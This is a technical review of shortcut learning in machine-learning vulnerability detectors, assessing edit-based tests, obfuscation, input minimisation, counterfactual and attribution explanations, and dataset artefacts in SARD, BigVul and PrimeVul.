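VIPer covers ten flaw types, including wrong buffer sizes, off-by-one errors, use of memory after the program has freed it, and risky calls to system functions. It represents each program as a graph and searches the graph for the pattern that defines a flaw type. In the example above, the pattern is a write of *n* bytes to a buffer shorter than *n*. VIPer then makes edits to the program that either keep or break the pattern.

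Das and colleagues trained five detectors on 366,419 SARD functions. ReVeal, DeepWukong and DeepDFA, which follows the flow of data, are graph-based, while LineVul and SySeVR read tokens. The researchers summarised each detector's reactions to edits for flaw type *f* as a satisfaction rate:

$$SR_f = \frac{K + C}{N_{\text{preserving}} + N_{\text{removing}}} \times 100$$

*K* is the number of flaw-preserving edits that left the prediction unchanged, *C* is the number of flaw-removing edits that changed it, and the denominator is the total number of edits.

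This combined rate can make a detector look better than it is. If there are nine flaw-preserving edits for every flaw-removing one, a detector that never changes its prediction scores 90%. Similarly, LineVul's combined rate on missing checks for negative array indices was 86–87%, even though its prediction never changed when these flaws were repaired. It is therefore better to report the two kinds of edit separately, as Das and colleagues also do. The table averages their results over the flaw types, giving each type equal weight.

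| Detector | Prediction kept after flaw-preserving edits | Prediction changed after flaw-removing edits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 98.6% | 28.1% |
| ReVeal | 98.7% | 10.1% |
| DeepDFA | 97.6% | 11.4% |
| LineVul | 100% | 0% |
| SySeVR | 93.8% | 30.3% |

On average, the detectors wrongly changed their prediction after about 2% of edits that preserved the flaw and wrongly kept it after about 84% of edits that removed the flaw. Most of their predictions on this code were therefore right for the wrong reason, in the sense that the detectors still reported a flaw after it was repaired.

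The averages for DeepWukong and SySeVR depend heavily on one flaw type, risky calls that read input. Both detectors changed their prediction after every repair of this type. VIPer has no flaw-preserving edit for these calls, because Das and colleagues found no equivalent function to substitute, so the two detectors may have reacted only to the missing function name. Without this type, the share of repairs that left the five detectors' predictions unchanged rises to 87%.

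SySeVR's results for memory that a program frees twice show why the flaw-preserving edits are needed. SySeVR changed its prediction after 92% of the repairs, but also after 36% of the edits that left the flaw in place. So although it reacts more often to repairs, part of the 92% is probably due to sensitivity to any change in the code.

LineVul's 100% and 0% mean that it never reacted to either kind of edit. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with neutral ones in another test, LineVul's precision fell by 68 percentage points, but its recall fell by less than one. It still caught the vulnerable functions but also flagged many clean ones. LineVul may have learned to pass functions with "good" in their names, a shortcut that works on some artificial test programs. If so, enlarging a buffer in a function called `bad` would not change its prediction.

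### A condition that is never true

Das and colleagues also tested the graph-based detectors with two edits that do not affect security. One inserts `printf("");`, which prints nothing, at the start of each function. The other inserts `if(0==1) return;`, which never runs. The table shows the change in recall in percentage points.

| Detector | Empty `printf` | Condition that is never true |
|---|---|---|
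| DeepWukong | −0.7 | −29.0 |
| ReVeal | −18.4 | −21.4 |
| DeepDFA | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers traced the second edit's effect to SARD. In 326 files, the "fix" for a risky system call was to put it behind a condition such as `if(5!=5)`, so that it never ran. A detector trained on these files could learn that an impossible condition means the code is safe. Adding such a condition to a vulnerable function would then hide the flaw. The edit wouldn't affect DeepDFA, because it doesn't alter the flow of data.

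This explanation is plausible for DeepWukong but doubtful for ReVeal. Adding an empty `printf`, which has nothing to do with SARD's fixes, reduced ReVeal's recall almost as much as adding the impossible condition. Das and colleagues also found that both edits affected ReVeal on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions, where developers are unlikely to have fixed flaws with `if(5!=5)`. ReVeal may simply be sensitive to extra nodes in its graph.

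Even for DeepWukong, the 326 files make up only 1.5% of the 22,080 in the dataset. The empty `printf` isn't a good control for it either, because DeepWukong uses only control and data dependencies, which this edit leaves unchanged. A fairer control would insert a condition unlike those in SARD's fixes. If DeepWukong's recall fell just as much, the impossible conditions in SARD would not be the cause of the drop. Retraining without the 326 files would also test this.

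### Restyling, renaming and obfuscating real code

SARD's programs are simple and mostly generated, so it matters whether detectors trained on real code behave the same way. The rewritten Zend function that LineVul stopped flagging came from a larger experiment in which Imgrund and colleagues rewrote BigVul's test functions in three ways, all meant to preserve the flaws:

- Restyling changes only spaces and line breaks. They used the program clang-format with the house styles of Chromium, Google, LLVM and Mozilla.
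- Renaming, which they call uglification, replaces each variable name with twelve random letters and deletes the comments.
- Obfuscation also renames functions, inserts useless statements and function definitions, and writes numbers in other notations.

The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, so guessing would score 50. Ranges cover the different styles or versions of a rewrite. The last column is for a LineVul model trained on code that the researchers first converted to a single style.

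| Test code | ReVeal | CodeT5+ | LineVul | LineVul trained on uniform style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 83.6 |
| Restyled | 63.4–63.6 | 59.0–59.2 | 57.7–59.0 | 67.6–68.7 |
| Renamed | 62.3–62.9 | 50.7–54.2 | 49.5–50.4 | 55.8–55.9 |
| Obfuscated | 49.8–50.5 | 37.1–53.6 | 40.6–52.1 | 53.6–57.3 |
| Causal accuracy | 64.2 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 67.5 |

LineVul scored almost 30 points higher than ReVeal on the original code, but moving spaces and line breaks alone dropped it below ReVeal. ReVeal's score hardly changed, as expected, because parsing code into a graph discards its layout. On obfuscated code, ReVeal also dropped to the level of guessing. LineVul and CodeT5+ fell well below 50% on one version, which means they flagged clean functions more often than vulnerable ones.

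Causal accuracy, in the last row, combines the rewrites into one estimate of how a detector would do if the code's appearance carried no information about the label. The researchers run the detector on several versions of each function and average its predictions:

$$P(\text{vulnerable} \mid do(C)) \approx \sum_a P(\text{vulnerable} \mid C, a)\,P(a)$$

*C* is the part of the code that makes it vulnerable or safe, and *a* is one way of writing it. The notation *do*(*C*), from causal inference, means setting *C* independently of everything else. A language model supplies the weight *P*(*a*) by estimating how likely each version is as real code. Suppose a detector gives a function a probability of 0.7 when restyled, 0.4 when renamed and 0.3 when obfuscated, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.42 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.57, so the function still counts as flagged. Causal accuracy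 is the balanced accuracy of these averaged predictions.

The confounding effect is the relative difference between causal accuracy and accuracy on the original code:

$$c = \frac{\text{causal accuracy} - \text{original accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

For LineVul, this is (58.71 − 93.09) / 93.09, or about −37%. For ReVeal, it is (64.18 − 63.57) / 63.57, or about +1%.

The 37% relative drop in LineVul's accuracy understates its loss, because guessing would still be 50% accurate. LineVul was 43.1 points more accurate than guessing on the original code, but its causal accuracy was only 8.7 points above guessing, so it lost about four fifths of its advantage.

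ReVeal's +1% may come from averaging its predictions across versions of the code, which can cancel out random errors. Its causal accuracy of 64.2 is higher than its accuracy on any single version, which would be impossible if the accuracies themselves were averaged. The average also hides ReVeal's failure on obfuscated code, presumably because such code looks unnatural and therefore gets little weight.

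Training on uniformly styled code raised LineVul's causal accuracy from 58.7% to 67.5%, the highest of all the models tested. Its balanced accuracy on unseen functions from Chromium and Debian also rose, from 50% to 64%. This is the strongest evidence that the original LineVul had learned something about how code looks that didn't carry over to other code.

Imgrund and colleagues also removed the code's layout by splitting the code into its basic symbols and separating these with single spaces. LineVul then reached a causal accuracy of 65.0% but only 55% on the new functions, so a high causal accuracy doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere.

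The model trained on uniformly styled code scored 83.6% on the original code but only about 68% on restyled code, even though the restyled code is closer to its training data. This is hard to explain, because a model that has never seen the original layout should not be able to benefit from it. Either some of the original layout survived in the training data, or vulnerable functions are unusual in some way that reformatting removes.

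### Whether the shortcut is in the dataset

By contrast, reformatting barely affected the LineVul model that Das and colleagues trained on SARD. When they re-indented the code with a standard editor, the model's precision fell by only 0.4 points and its recall by 0.03. The two models share an architecture, so the most likely explanation is that layout predicts the label in BigVul but not in SARD, and only the BigVul model learned to rely on it.

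The two datasets were edited differently, though. Changing only the indentation is a milder edit than applying clang-format, which also moves line breaks, and it may barely alter generated programs that already follow a template. Applying clang-format to both datasets would make the comparison fair.

*Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* contains better evidence about BigVul. Its LineVul model had an F1 far below the published 0.91. To find out why, the researchers repeated their preprocessing one step at a time, retraining LineVul and UniXcoder, another language model for code, after each step.

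| BigVul code | LineVul F1 | UniXcoder F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Blank lines removed | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Comments removed too | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Spaces at the start and end of lines removed too | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The models were retrained each time, so unfamiliar formatting can't explain the drop. Removing those spaces took information about the label out of the training data. Some of that information could be legitimate, since indentation shows which statements belong together, but in C the braces show that too. The researchers suggest that such models attend to every token, even meaningless ones. That explains how the models could use the spaces, but the spaces would help only if they differed between vulnerable and clean functions.

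It is unclear what the difference consists of, but it may come from the labelling. *DiverseVul* (2023) lists among its label errors functions in which the fixing commit changed only the spaces. In such a pair, the version labelled vulnerable is always the one with the spacing that the commit tidied. *LineVD* dropped functions of this kind from BigVul before training.

Removing the spaces cut LineVul's recall from 81% to 37%, a loss of 44 points. Labelling errors are probably too rare to explain all of that loss. Of the 100 BigVul functions that Risse and colleagues checked, at most 32 can have been labelled wrongly because of purely cosmetic changes.

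Imgrund and colleagues suggest another cause, namely that projects have their own styles and some contribute more vulnerable functions than others. Layout would then help a model recognise the project. The software used to build BigVul may also have saved the two classes with slightly different spacing. Counting tabs, leading spaces and trailing spaces in each class, first overall and then within single projects, would distinguish these explanations. Nobody seems to have published such a count, although it would take only minutes to compute.

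Until someone does, a higher score on BigVul is hard to interpret for any model that reads layout. *VulStyle* (2026), for example, adds coding-style features and reports an F1 on BigVul 4 to 48 points higher than the models it is compared with. Those features might help find careless code, or they might make the shortcut easier to use.

Whitespace also affects which lines are labelled vulnerable. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) examined 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions. In 946 of them (5.9%), the fix only added code, but a line-by-line comparison still marked old lines as changed, for example because they had been indented inside a new `if` block. An explanation that highlights such a line will seem to have found the flaw.

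### Shrinking a function until the prediction changes

The edits so far require somebody to decide in advance what to change. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, let a program search for the edit. They start with a vulnerable function that the detector has flagged and delete as much of it as possible without losing the alarm:

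1. Split the function's tokens into two halves and try each half on its own.
2. Keep a shortened version if it compiles, the detector still flags it, and it contains no new bug.
3. If no piece qualifies, split the tokens more finely, and try both the pieces and what remains when each is left out.
4. Stop when removing any single token would break one of the conditions.
5. Check whether the original flaw is still in what remains.

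The search adapts delta debugging, which developers use to shorten inputs that crash a program. It can find edits that remove the flaw but after which the detector still flags the code.

In one Juliet program, a loop copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. A network with an F1 score of 0.97 flagged the program, and still flagged it after the search had deleted the copying and left the loop as `for (;;)`. The researchers count this as a failure because the buffer overflow is gone. But the remaining code contains an endless loop, so "vulnerable" is a somewhat reasonable prediction.

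Signal-aware recall is the share of all vulnerable functions that the detector flags and whose shortened version still contains the flaw. Suneja and colleagues calculated it for three networks on three datasets. The table shows the results for the graph-based network. s-bAbI is a set of generated programs with buffer overflows, and the GitHub functions come from five real projects, including OpenSSL and FFmpeg.

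| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Correct alarms that kept the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 99.7% | 62.7% | 63% |
| Juliet | 99.9% | 76.8% | 77% |
| GitHub | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87% |

On s-bAbI, more than a third of the correct alarms did not depend on the flaw. The figure for GitHub looks better than it is. About 13% of the correctly flagged functions could not be shortened, mostly because they didn't compile on the researchers' machines. These functions kept their flaws, so they presumably count as successes. The detectors were also only 57–60% accurate on this dataset.

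One of the three networks treats code as a kind of image, one as a sequence and one as a graph, yet 97% of the functions they correctly flagged in Juliet were the same. Suneja and colleagues think all three had picked up the same peculiarities of the dataset, which fits the contrast between BigVul and SARD. The overlap could also mean that nearly every function in Juliet is easy, since each network caught about 99% or more of the vulnerable ones.

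Signal-aware recall is an upper bound on how often the detector depends on the flaw. The search stops at the first version from which it can't remove another token, and deleting tokens in a different order might have led to a version without the flaw. On the other hand, the search tries many odd fragments, and it takes only one that the detector wrongly flags to count as a failure. Some failures may therefore show how the detector handles strange code instead of what it relied on in the original.

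A flaw-preserving edit from the same paper is easier to interpret:

```c
int a = 93;
char arr[55];
arr[a] = 'X';
return 0;
```

The third line writes far beyond the end of the array. A graph network with an F1 of 0.99 flagged this code, but stopped flagging it when the researchers inserted `a = 43;` after the write. The new line runs too late to prevent the out-of-bounds write. But 43 is a valid position in the array, so the network may have compared the array's size with the numbers in the code, regardless of the order of the statements.

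### Finding the smallest change that flips the prediction

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents CFExplainer, which looks for a few edges in the program graph whose removal changes a graph-based detector's prediction from "vulnerable" to "clean". GNNExplainer instead finds a subgraph that is enough to keep the prediction, but that subgraph may include much that the prediction doesn't depend on.

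Trying every combination of edges would take too long, so CFExplainer gives each edge a strength between 0 and 1 and adjusts the strengths gradually to minimise

$$L = \alpha\,P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \tilde A) + (1 - \alpha)\,d(\tilde A, A)$$

*A* is the original set of edges, *Ã* is the weakened set, and *d* measures the difference between them. The first term pushes the prediction towards "clean", and the second keeps the change small. The parameter α balances the two, and the researchers set it between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the detector. CFExplainer then removes the eight weakest edges. It also tries all combinations of these eight, at most 255, to find smaller sets that flip the prediction.

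The flaw CVE-2017-13001 in the network tool tcpdump involves copying a name into a buffer without putting a zero byte directly after the last copied character. CFExplainer's smallest change pointed to the statement that writes the zero byte. GradCAM and another method missed the relevant lines, and the remaining methods flagged them along with several unrelated statements.

Chu and colleagues compared CFExplainer with six other methods on BigVul. The table shows how often an explanation included at least one line that the fix deleted or changed, for detectors built on four types of graph network.

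| Detector | CFExplainer | GNNExplainer | Average of all six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 61.2% | 59.1% | 49.3% |
| GGNN | 61.3% | 61.3% | 54.7% |
| GIN | 60.1% | 53.4% | 46.9% |
| GraphConv | 53.8% | 53.1% | 47.0% |

CFExplainer is clearly better than the average method, but its lead over GNNExplainer is substantial only for GIN. The paper gives no figure for randomly chosen edges. Only about 14% of the statements in CFExplainer's explanations were part of the fix.

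The researchers also measured the probability of necessity, which is the share of explanations whose removal changes the prediction. CFExplainer did best for all four detectors, as expected, because it is optimised to flip the prediction.

Chu and colleagues present the removed edges as the root cause of the vulnerability, but a change that flips the prediction doesn't have to repair the code. If a detector flags every function with `strcpy`, the smallest change will cut off the `strcpy` call even where the copy is safe. They acknowledge that a detector with biased patterns can undermine the explanations, and recommend using CFExplainer with accurate detectors. That advice is sensible for repairing code, but someone diagnosing a detector is looking for flips caused by irrelevant edges.

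### When an edit is misleading

CFExplainer edits the graph, so the result may not match any program. For example, removing a data-flow edge while keeping both statements produces a graph in which a value is set in one statement and used in the other but never passes between them. As with deleted lines, the prediction may change only because the edited graph is unusual.

Edits to source code can be unnatural too. Few programmers write `if(0==1) return;` or name a variable with twelve random letters. Renaming can also remove useful information, such as the hint in `buf_len` that the variable holds a size, and Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a detector legitimately needs some of this information. A drop in accuracy after renaming is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than a drop after restyling.

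Other edits change more than intended. When VIPer copies 41 bytes instead of 40 in the SARD example, the program also reads one byte past the end of `source`, which is a second flaw. Shortening the copy to ten bytes prevents the overflow but transfers only two and a half integers, which no programmer would want. Das and colleagues checked the edits in 363 files by hand but don't report how many failed.

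An edit can change a detector's prediction just by making the function longer, which is easy to overlook. LineVul's input is limited to about 510 tokens, so inserting harmless statements at the top of a function can push the flaw past the limit. Replacing short variable names with long random ones can have the same effect.

A detector that still flags a real function after somebody fixes a flaw can also be correct, because the function may have another flaw. This is less of a problem with SARD's deliberately planted flaws.

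Control edits help with most of these difficulties. Each edit that removes a flaw can be paired with a harmless edit of the same kind and size elsewhere in the function, such as enlarging a buffer that was already big enough. If the detector changes its prediction after 40% of the repairs but also after 35% of the harmless edits, only the five-point difference is evidence that it depends on the flaw. Counting tokens before and after each edit catches cases where the flaw has moved out of the detector's input range.

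Developers' patches also provide edits that remove flaws, and these edits look natural because people wrote them. Ouchebara and Dupont found that the median fix deletes, changes or inserts two statements, about 8% of the function. A patch may also include unrelated changes, so a detector that responds to the whole patch may not be responding to the repair. Applying the patch one statement at a time shows which change the detector responded to.

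## Finding the causes of missed vulnerabilities and false alarms

A missed vulnerability and a false alarm can have the same cause. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a ZIP-reading function in the operating system SerenityOS. The vulnerable version checks too few lengths, so it can read past the end of a buffer, and the fix adds the missing checks. A CodeBERT model flagged the fixed version but not the vulnerable one. The researchers then added wordless comments to the vulnerable version, using as many tokens as the fix had added. The model flagged this version too, so the extra length was probably enough to trigger the alarm.

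An attribution method might well have highlighted the new checks in the fixed version. An analyst who stopped there would have concluded that the model mistakes checks for flaws. An explanation of a single error suggests a cause, but the analyst still has to compare it with other predictions and test it.

### Reading the explanation of a miss

A detector misses some vulnerabilities only because of where its threshold is set. In *It turns out that ML-based Vulnerability Detection is not solved at all*, Norton (2026) tested seven models on twelve datasets. Choosing the threshold on validation data instead of using 0.5 improved F1 in 96.7% of experiments, by 0.148 on average for models trained with the standard loss. Changing the threshold may therefore be enough to catch a vulnerable function that scores 0.45, but an explanation is needed to find out why one scores 0.02.

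If the label is correct and the score is low, the analyst should check whether the flawed code fit within the model's input. Bian and colleagues found that, in PrimeVul's training data, 79% of the fixes in vulnerable functions of more than 4,000 tokens lay entirely beyond CodeBERT's limit of about 510 tokens. The cut-off lines have no attribution scores, and a viewer that displays them without colour makes them look like lines that the model processed but that had no effect on the score. The analyst can then run the detector on a shorter excerpt containing the flaw to see whether it detects the flaw.

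If the flaw was visible, the model may have ignored it or let other code outweigh it. Suppose a detector misses the flaw in this longer version of `greet`:

```c
1  void greet(const char *name, const char *title) {
2      char buf[16], head[8];
3      if (strlen(title) >= sizeof(head)) return;
4      strcpy(head, title);
5      strcpy(buf, name);
6      printf("%s %s\n", head, buf);
7  }
```

Line 3 checks the length of `title`, but nothing checks the length of `name`, so line 5 can overflow `buf`. The detector outputs 0.31 for this function and 0.10 for the neutral baseline, so the scores from integrated gradients add up to 0.21. Here are two hypothetical explanations that fit these numbers:

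| Line | Flaw ignored | Flaw outweighed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (checks `title`) | −0.02 | −0.33 |
| 4 (safe copy) | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| 5 (the flaw) | +0.01 | +0.37 |
| All others | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| Total | +0.21 | +0.21 |

Different edits test the two explanations. If the detector ignores the flaw, adding a length check for `name` should barely change its output. If the check on line 3 outweighs the flaw, removing all the code that handles `title` should trigger the alarm, even though the flaw on line 5 stays the same. A detector that ignores a type of flaw may need more training examples of it, while one that treats any length check as a sign of safety needs examples in which the check protects the wrong variable.

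Attention weights would not help here because they have no sign, and only signed scores can show that one line outweighed another. The analyst also needs to know which output the scores explain. Some tools explain the predicted class, so for a missed vulnerability, a positive score means that the line pushed the prediction towards "clean".

For prompted language models, the analyst has to examine the rest of the prompt as well as the function being checked. *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection* applied integrated gradients to a model with 7 billion parameters that received labelled examples in its prompt. Of the 50 tokens with the highest scores, 40% to 52% belonged to the examples and less than 2% to the vulnerable code, even when the prediction was correct. Chance might give a similar result if the examples fill half the prompt and the flaw is a single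 line. Swapping the examples and rerunning the model would show whether they caused a particular miss.

### Reading the explanation of a false alarm

To find the cause of a false alarm, an analyst looks at the scores that pushed the output towards "vulnerable". Suppose a detector flags a clean function, and the explanation assigns most of the relevance to a `memcpy` call. The analyst then looks for vulnerable training functions with similar calls, because the detector probably learned the association from them. If there are hardly any, the call is unlikely to be the cause, and the explanation may be wrong.

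The next step is to find a vulnerable function with a similar call and run the detector on its patched version. If the detector flags the patched version too, its prediction depends on something the two versions share, such as the call itself. If it doesn't flag the patched version, it has probably learned something about the flaw, and the false alarm may have a more understandable cause, such as the function relying on its callers to check the length. The pair should come from data held back from training, since the detector may have memorized the labels of patched functions it was trained on.

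The probabilities a detector gives the vulnerable and fixed versions of the same code are informative even if both are on the same side of the threshold. Bian and colleagues used a measure called PairRank, which is how often the vulnerable version scores higher than the fixed one. Guessing would give 50%. On 564 pairs from PrimeVul, four models based on CodeBERT and similar networks reached only 42% to 46%, so they were slightly more likely to score the fixed version higher.

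### From single errors to a common cause

A feature that explains one error may be a coincidence, so it helps to work with groups of errors:

1. Sort misses and false alarms separately by flaw type, project, function length and whether the flaw was within the model's input. Then group errors with similar explanations. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, suggest this to avoid reading every explanation, and themselves grouped identical ones before choosing examples.
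2. Compare the attributions with those for correct predictions on functions with the same label. If comments score highly in 40% of misses but also in 40% of the vulnerable functions that the detector caught, they don't explain the misses.
3. Count how often the suspected feature occurs in vulnerable and clean training functions. This shows whether the detector could have learned the association from the data.
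4. Change the feature without changing whether the code is vulnerable, and rerun the detector. Make a similar change elsewhere as a control, and use some errors that played no part in forming the hypothesis.

Bian and colleagues followed much the same steps in their study of function length, but used the detectors' probabilities instead of attributions. They first grouped the 564 pairs by how much longer the fix had made the function. The table shows PairRank for two of the four models and leaves out 25 pairs in which both functions were the same length.

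| Effect of the fix on length | Pairs | CodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 64 | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Up to 2% longer | 176 | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| 2–5% longer | 89 | 43.8% | 41.0% |
| 5–15% longer | 119 | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| More than 15% longer | 91 | 25.8% | 19.2% |

The more code a fix added, the more often the models ranked the fixed version as more dangerous. They may have learned to associate length with vulnerability, since only 0.27% of the shortest fifth of PrimeVul's training functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Ranking functions by length alone gives a ROC-AUC of 0.813, nearly as good as CodeBERT's 0.836. But fixes made 81% of the vulnerable training functions longer, so a detector that relies on length will tend to rank a fixed function above its vulnerable version.

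These counts don't prove that the models use length, because a longer fix also contains more new code. To separate the two, the researchers padded the vulnerable version with comments until it was as long as the fixed one. If *x*⁺ is the vulnerable version, *x̃* the padded one, *x*⁻ the fixed one and *s* the predicted probability, then

$$s(x^+) - s(x^-) = \underbrace{s(x^+) - s(\tilde x)}_{\text{effect of length}} + \underbrace{s(\tilde x) - s(x^-)}_{\text{effect of content}}$$

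Suppose the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.45. The content term is +0.05, so at equal length the model correctly favors the fixed version. The length term is −0.20, which brings the total to −0.15.

The researchers ran this test on 133 pairs in which the fix had lengthened the function and all the changes were within the model's input. They used real comments from clean functions as padding, excluding any that mentioned checks, bounds or errors. The table shows PairRank.

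| Versions compared | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 12% | 28% | 22% | 19% |
| Both padded equally | 20% | 33% | 30% | 23% |
| Vulnerable version padded to equal length | 83% | 49% | 56% | 77% |
| Vulnerable version padded until longer | 91% | 59% | 70% | 89% |

Padding both versions with comments changed little, so the presence of comments alone did not reverse the ranking. When the two versions were the same length, CodeBERT and CodeT5 ranked most pairs correctly, which means they had learned something about the fixes. UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT performed close to chance.

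The result depends on what the padding contains. When the comments contained only hyphens, padding the vulnerable version until it was longer raised CodeBERT's PairRank to just 45% and left GraphCodeBERT's at 20%. The words in the comments must have contributed, and for GraphCodeBERT they seem to matter more than length. The 133 pairs were also unusually bad cases. Before padding, CodeBERT ranked only 12% of them correctly, compared with 42% of all pairs.

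### LEMNA and the errors of other security classifiers

In 2018, Guo and colleagues had already used explanations to diagnose and reduce errors in classifiers for two tasks other than vulnerability detection. One classifier found where functions begin in compiled programs, whose bytes don't mark these points, and the other recognised malicious PDF files. The function-start classifier was a recurrent network, which reads bytes in sequence. The researchers trained four versions of it on 2,200 programs, one version for each of the compiler's optimisation levels. They trained the PDF classifier on 135 features of 4,999 malicious and 5,000 harmless files. All five classifiers had precision and recall above 98%.

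LEMNA explains a prediction by blanking out random sets of features to make 500 variants of the input, and running the classifier on each. It then fits a mixture of *K* linear models to the results:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(\beta_k x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S$$

Here π*ₖ* is the weight of model *k*, β*ₖ* contains its coefficients for the *M* features, and ε*ₖ* is its error. The limit *S* keeps the coefficients of neighbouring features similar, because an instruction usually spans several bytes. LEMNA picks the linear model that fits best around the input and ranks the features by that model's coefficients. LEMNA's approximations were off by 0.01 to 0.03 on average, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for LIME, which fits a single linear model.

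In the explanations of errors, misleading patterns outweighed useful ones. The classifier missed the start of one function mainly because of the bytes `50 fd`, part of a jump instruction that nearly always occurs in the middle of a function. Here, it was the last instruction before a new function. One false alarm was mainly due to the byte `c3`, the return instruction that normally ends a function. The compiler had placed it in the middle of a function to make the program faster, and the classifier wrongly labeled the next byte as the start of another function.

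To reduce such errors, Guo and colleagues replaced the five most misleading features of each misclassified example with random values and kept the correct label. In the missed case, for example, they replaced `50 fd` with random bytes and left the function start where it was. They made 2 to 15 such samples per error, added them to the training data and retrained the model.

| Classifier | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
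|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function start, no optimisation | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Function start, level 1 | 48 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Function start, level 2 | 107 | 59 | 129 | 62 |
| Function start, level 3 | 83 | 15 | 41 | 39 |
| PDF malware | 28 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

The four function-start classifiers made 445 errors before retraining and 227 after, but false alarms at levels 1 and 3 hardly changed. The researchers apparently made the new training samples from the same test errors they later recounted. If so, the classifiers were retrained on slightly altered versions of the test cases they had got wrong, and their results on new programs could be worse. Extra samples of difficult cases may also help no matter which bytes are changed, so a control that randomised five randomly chosen features would show how much the explanations contributed.

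This method doesn't transfer directly to source code. A function start is still a function start with random bytes next to it, but replacing the tokens in `strcpy(buf, name)` could remove the flaw or stop the code compiling. The new sample would then have the wrong label. For vulnerability detectors, new samples need edits that are known to keep or remove the flaw.

### LineVul's hits and misses on BigVul

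In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2025), Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski diagnosed a vulnerability detector in this way and then changed its data and model. They retrained LineVul on BigVul, using the dataset's original training and test split, and reached an F1 of 0.92, close to the published 0.91.

| 18,864 test functions | Flagged | Passed |
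|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (1,055) | 937 | 118 |
| Clean (17,809) | 38 | 17,771 |

The researchers calculated each line's relevance with a version of integrated gradients and treated every line with a positive total score as contributing to the prediction. They also tried saliency and DeepLIFT, but both gave only positive scores for LineVul, so they could not have shown which lines counted against a prediction.

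In the 937 correctly flagged functions, 62% of the vulnerable lines had a positive total score. After reading the explanations, the researchers suspected that LineVul relied on two shortcuts. First, it gave positive scores to lines that managed memory or validated input but were not vulnerable. To teach the model that such lines also occur in safe code, the researchers added the patched versions of vulnerable functions to the clean examples, which made that class 5% larger. The second suspected shortcut was the use of comments, which had received positive scores in 39% of the correctly flagged functions.

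They removed all comments and then dropped the 3,184 vulnerable functions that no longer differed from their patched versions.

They also read the explanations of all 118 misses and concluded that the main cause was CodeBERT's 512-token input limit. So they replaced CodeBERT with LongCoder, which accepts up to 4,096 tokens, although their hardware restricted it to 1,024. The table shows all the results. MCC is the correlation between predicted and true labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

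| Dataset | Base model | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC | Vulnerable lines with a positive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | CodeBERT | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 62% |
| Original | LongCoder | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | not reported |
| Cleaned | CodeBERT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| Cleaned | LongCoder | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | not reported |

They set the 38 false alarms aside because there were so few. That is understandable, but the test set did not yet contain patched versions, which are the clean functions that a detector relying on shortcuts is most likely to flag.

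### What the 62% and 39% measure

The 62% is a share of lines, so it doesn't determine the share of predictions that were based on vulnerable lines. Al Debeyan and colleagues nevertheless infer from it that in 38% of cases, LineVul's predictions were not based on the vulnerable lines. Suppose ten functions have five vulnerable lines each, and three of the five have positive totals in each function. Only 60% of the vulnerable lines have positive totals, but every prediction is based partly on vulnerable lines. Now suppose one function has 62 vulnerable lines, all with positive totals, and 38 other functions have one vulnerable line each, none with a positive total. The share of lines is 62%, but only one prediction in 39 has any support from a vulnerable line.

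The abstract also gives 43% of cases instead of 38%, and according to the conclusion, LineVul relied on the vulnerable lines in 57% of cases. One of these pairs of numbers must be a mistake or come from another version of the experiment. A 2025 thesis, *Towards robust software vulnerability detection* by Debeyan and Hall, gives the F1 after the improvements as 97% instead of 96%.

Whichever figure is right, it needs to be compared with the share of harmless lines that have positive totals, which the paper doesn't give. If that share is also around 62%, the explanations don't favor vulnerable lines. Any positive total counts, however small, so an explanation that gave every line a score of 0.001 would reach 100%. Detection Alignment at least takes account of how much relevance a line has.

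The figure for comments has the same problem. If a comment line is as likely to have a positive total as a negative one, a function with three comment lines has at least one positive total 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If 45% of functions had three comment lines each and the rest had none, that would be enough to produce the reported 39%. It would be better to compare the average score of comments in vulnerable and clean functions, or to measure how the output changes when comments are deleted.

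Bian and colleagues' padding experiment provides more direct evidence that comments can affect a detector. Adding real comments to vulnerable PrimeVul functions raised CodeBERT's probability in about 98% of the 133 pairs. But adding declarations of unused variables raised it in about 95%, so comments may matter partly because they take up space. Deleting comments changes a function's length as well as its wording.

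### Whether the token limit caused the misses

The paper reports that 69% of BigVul's vulnerable lines are beyond the 512-token limit (68% elsewhere in the paper). Those lines get no scores, so at most 31% of all vulnerable lines could have positive totals, which is hard to reconcile with the 62%.

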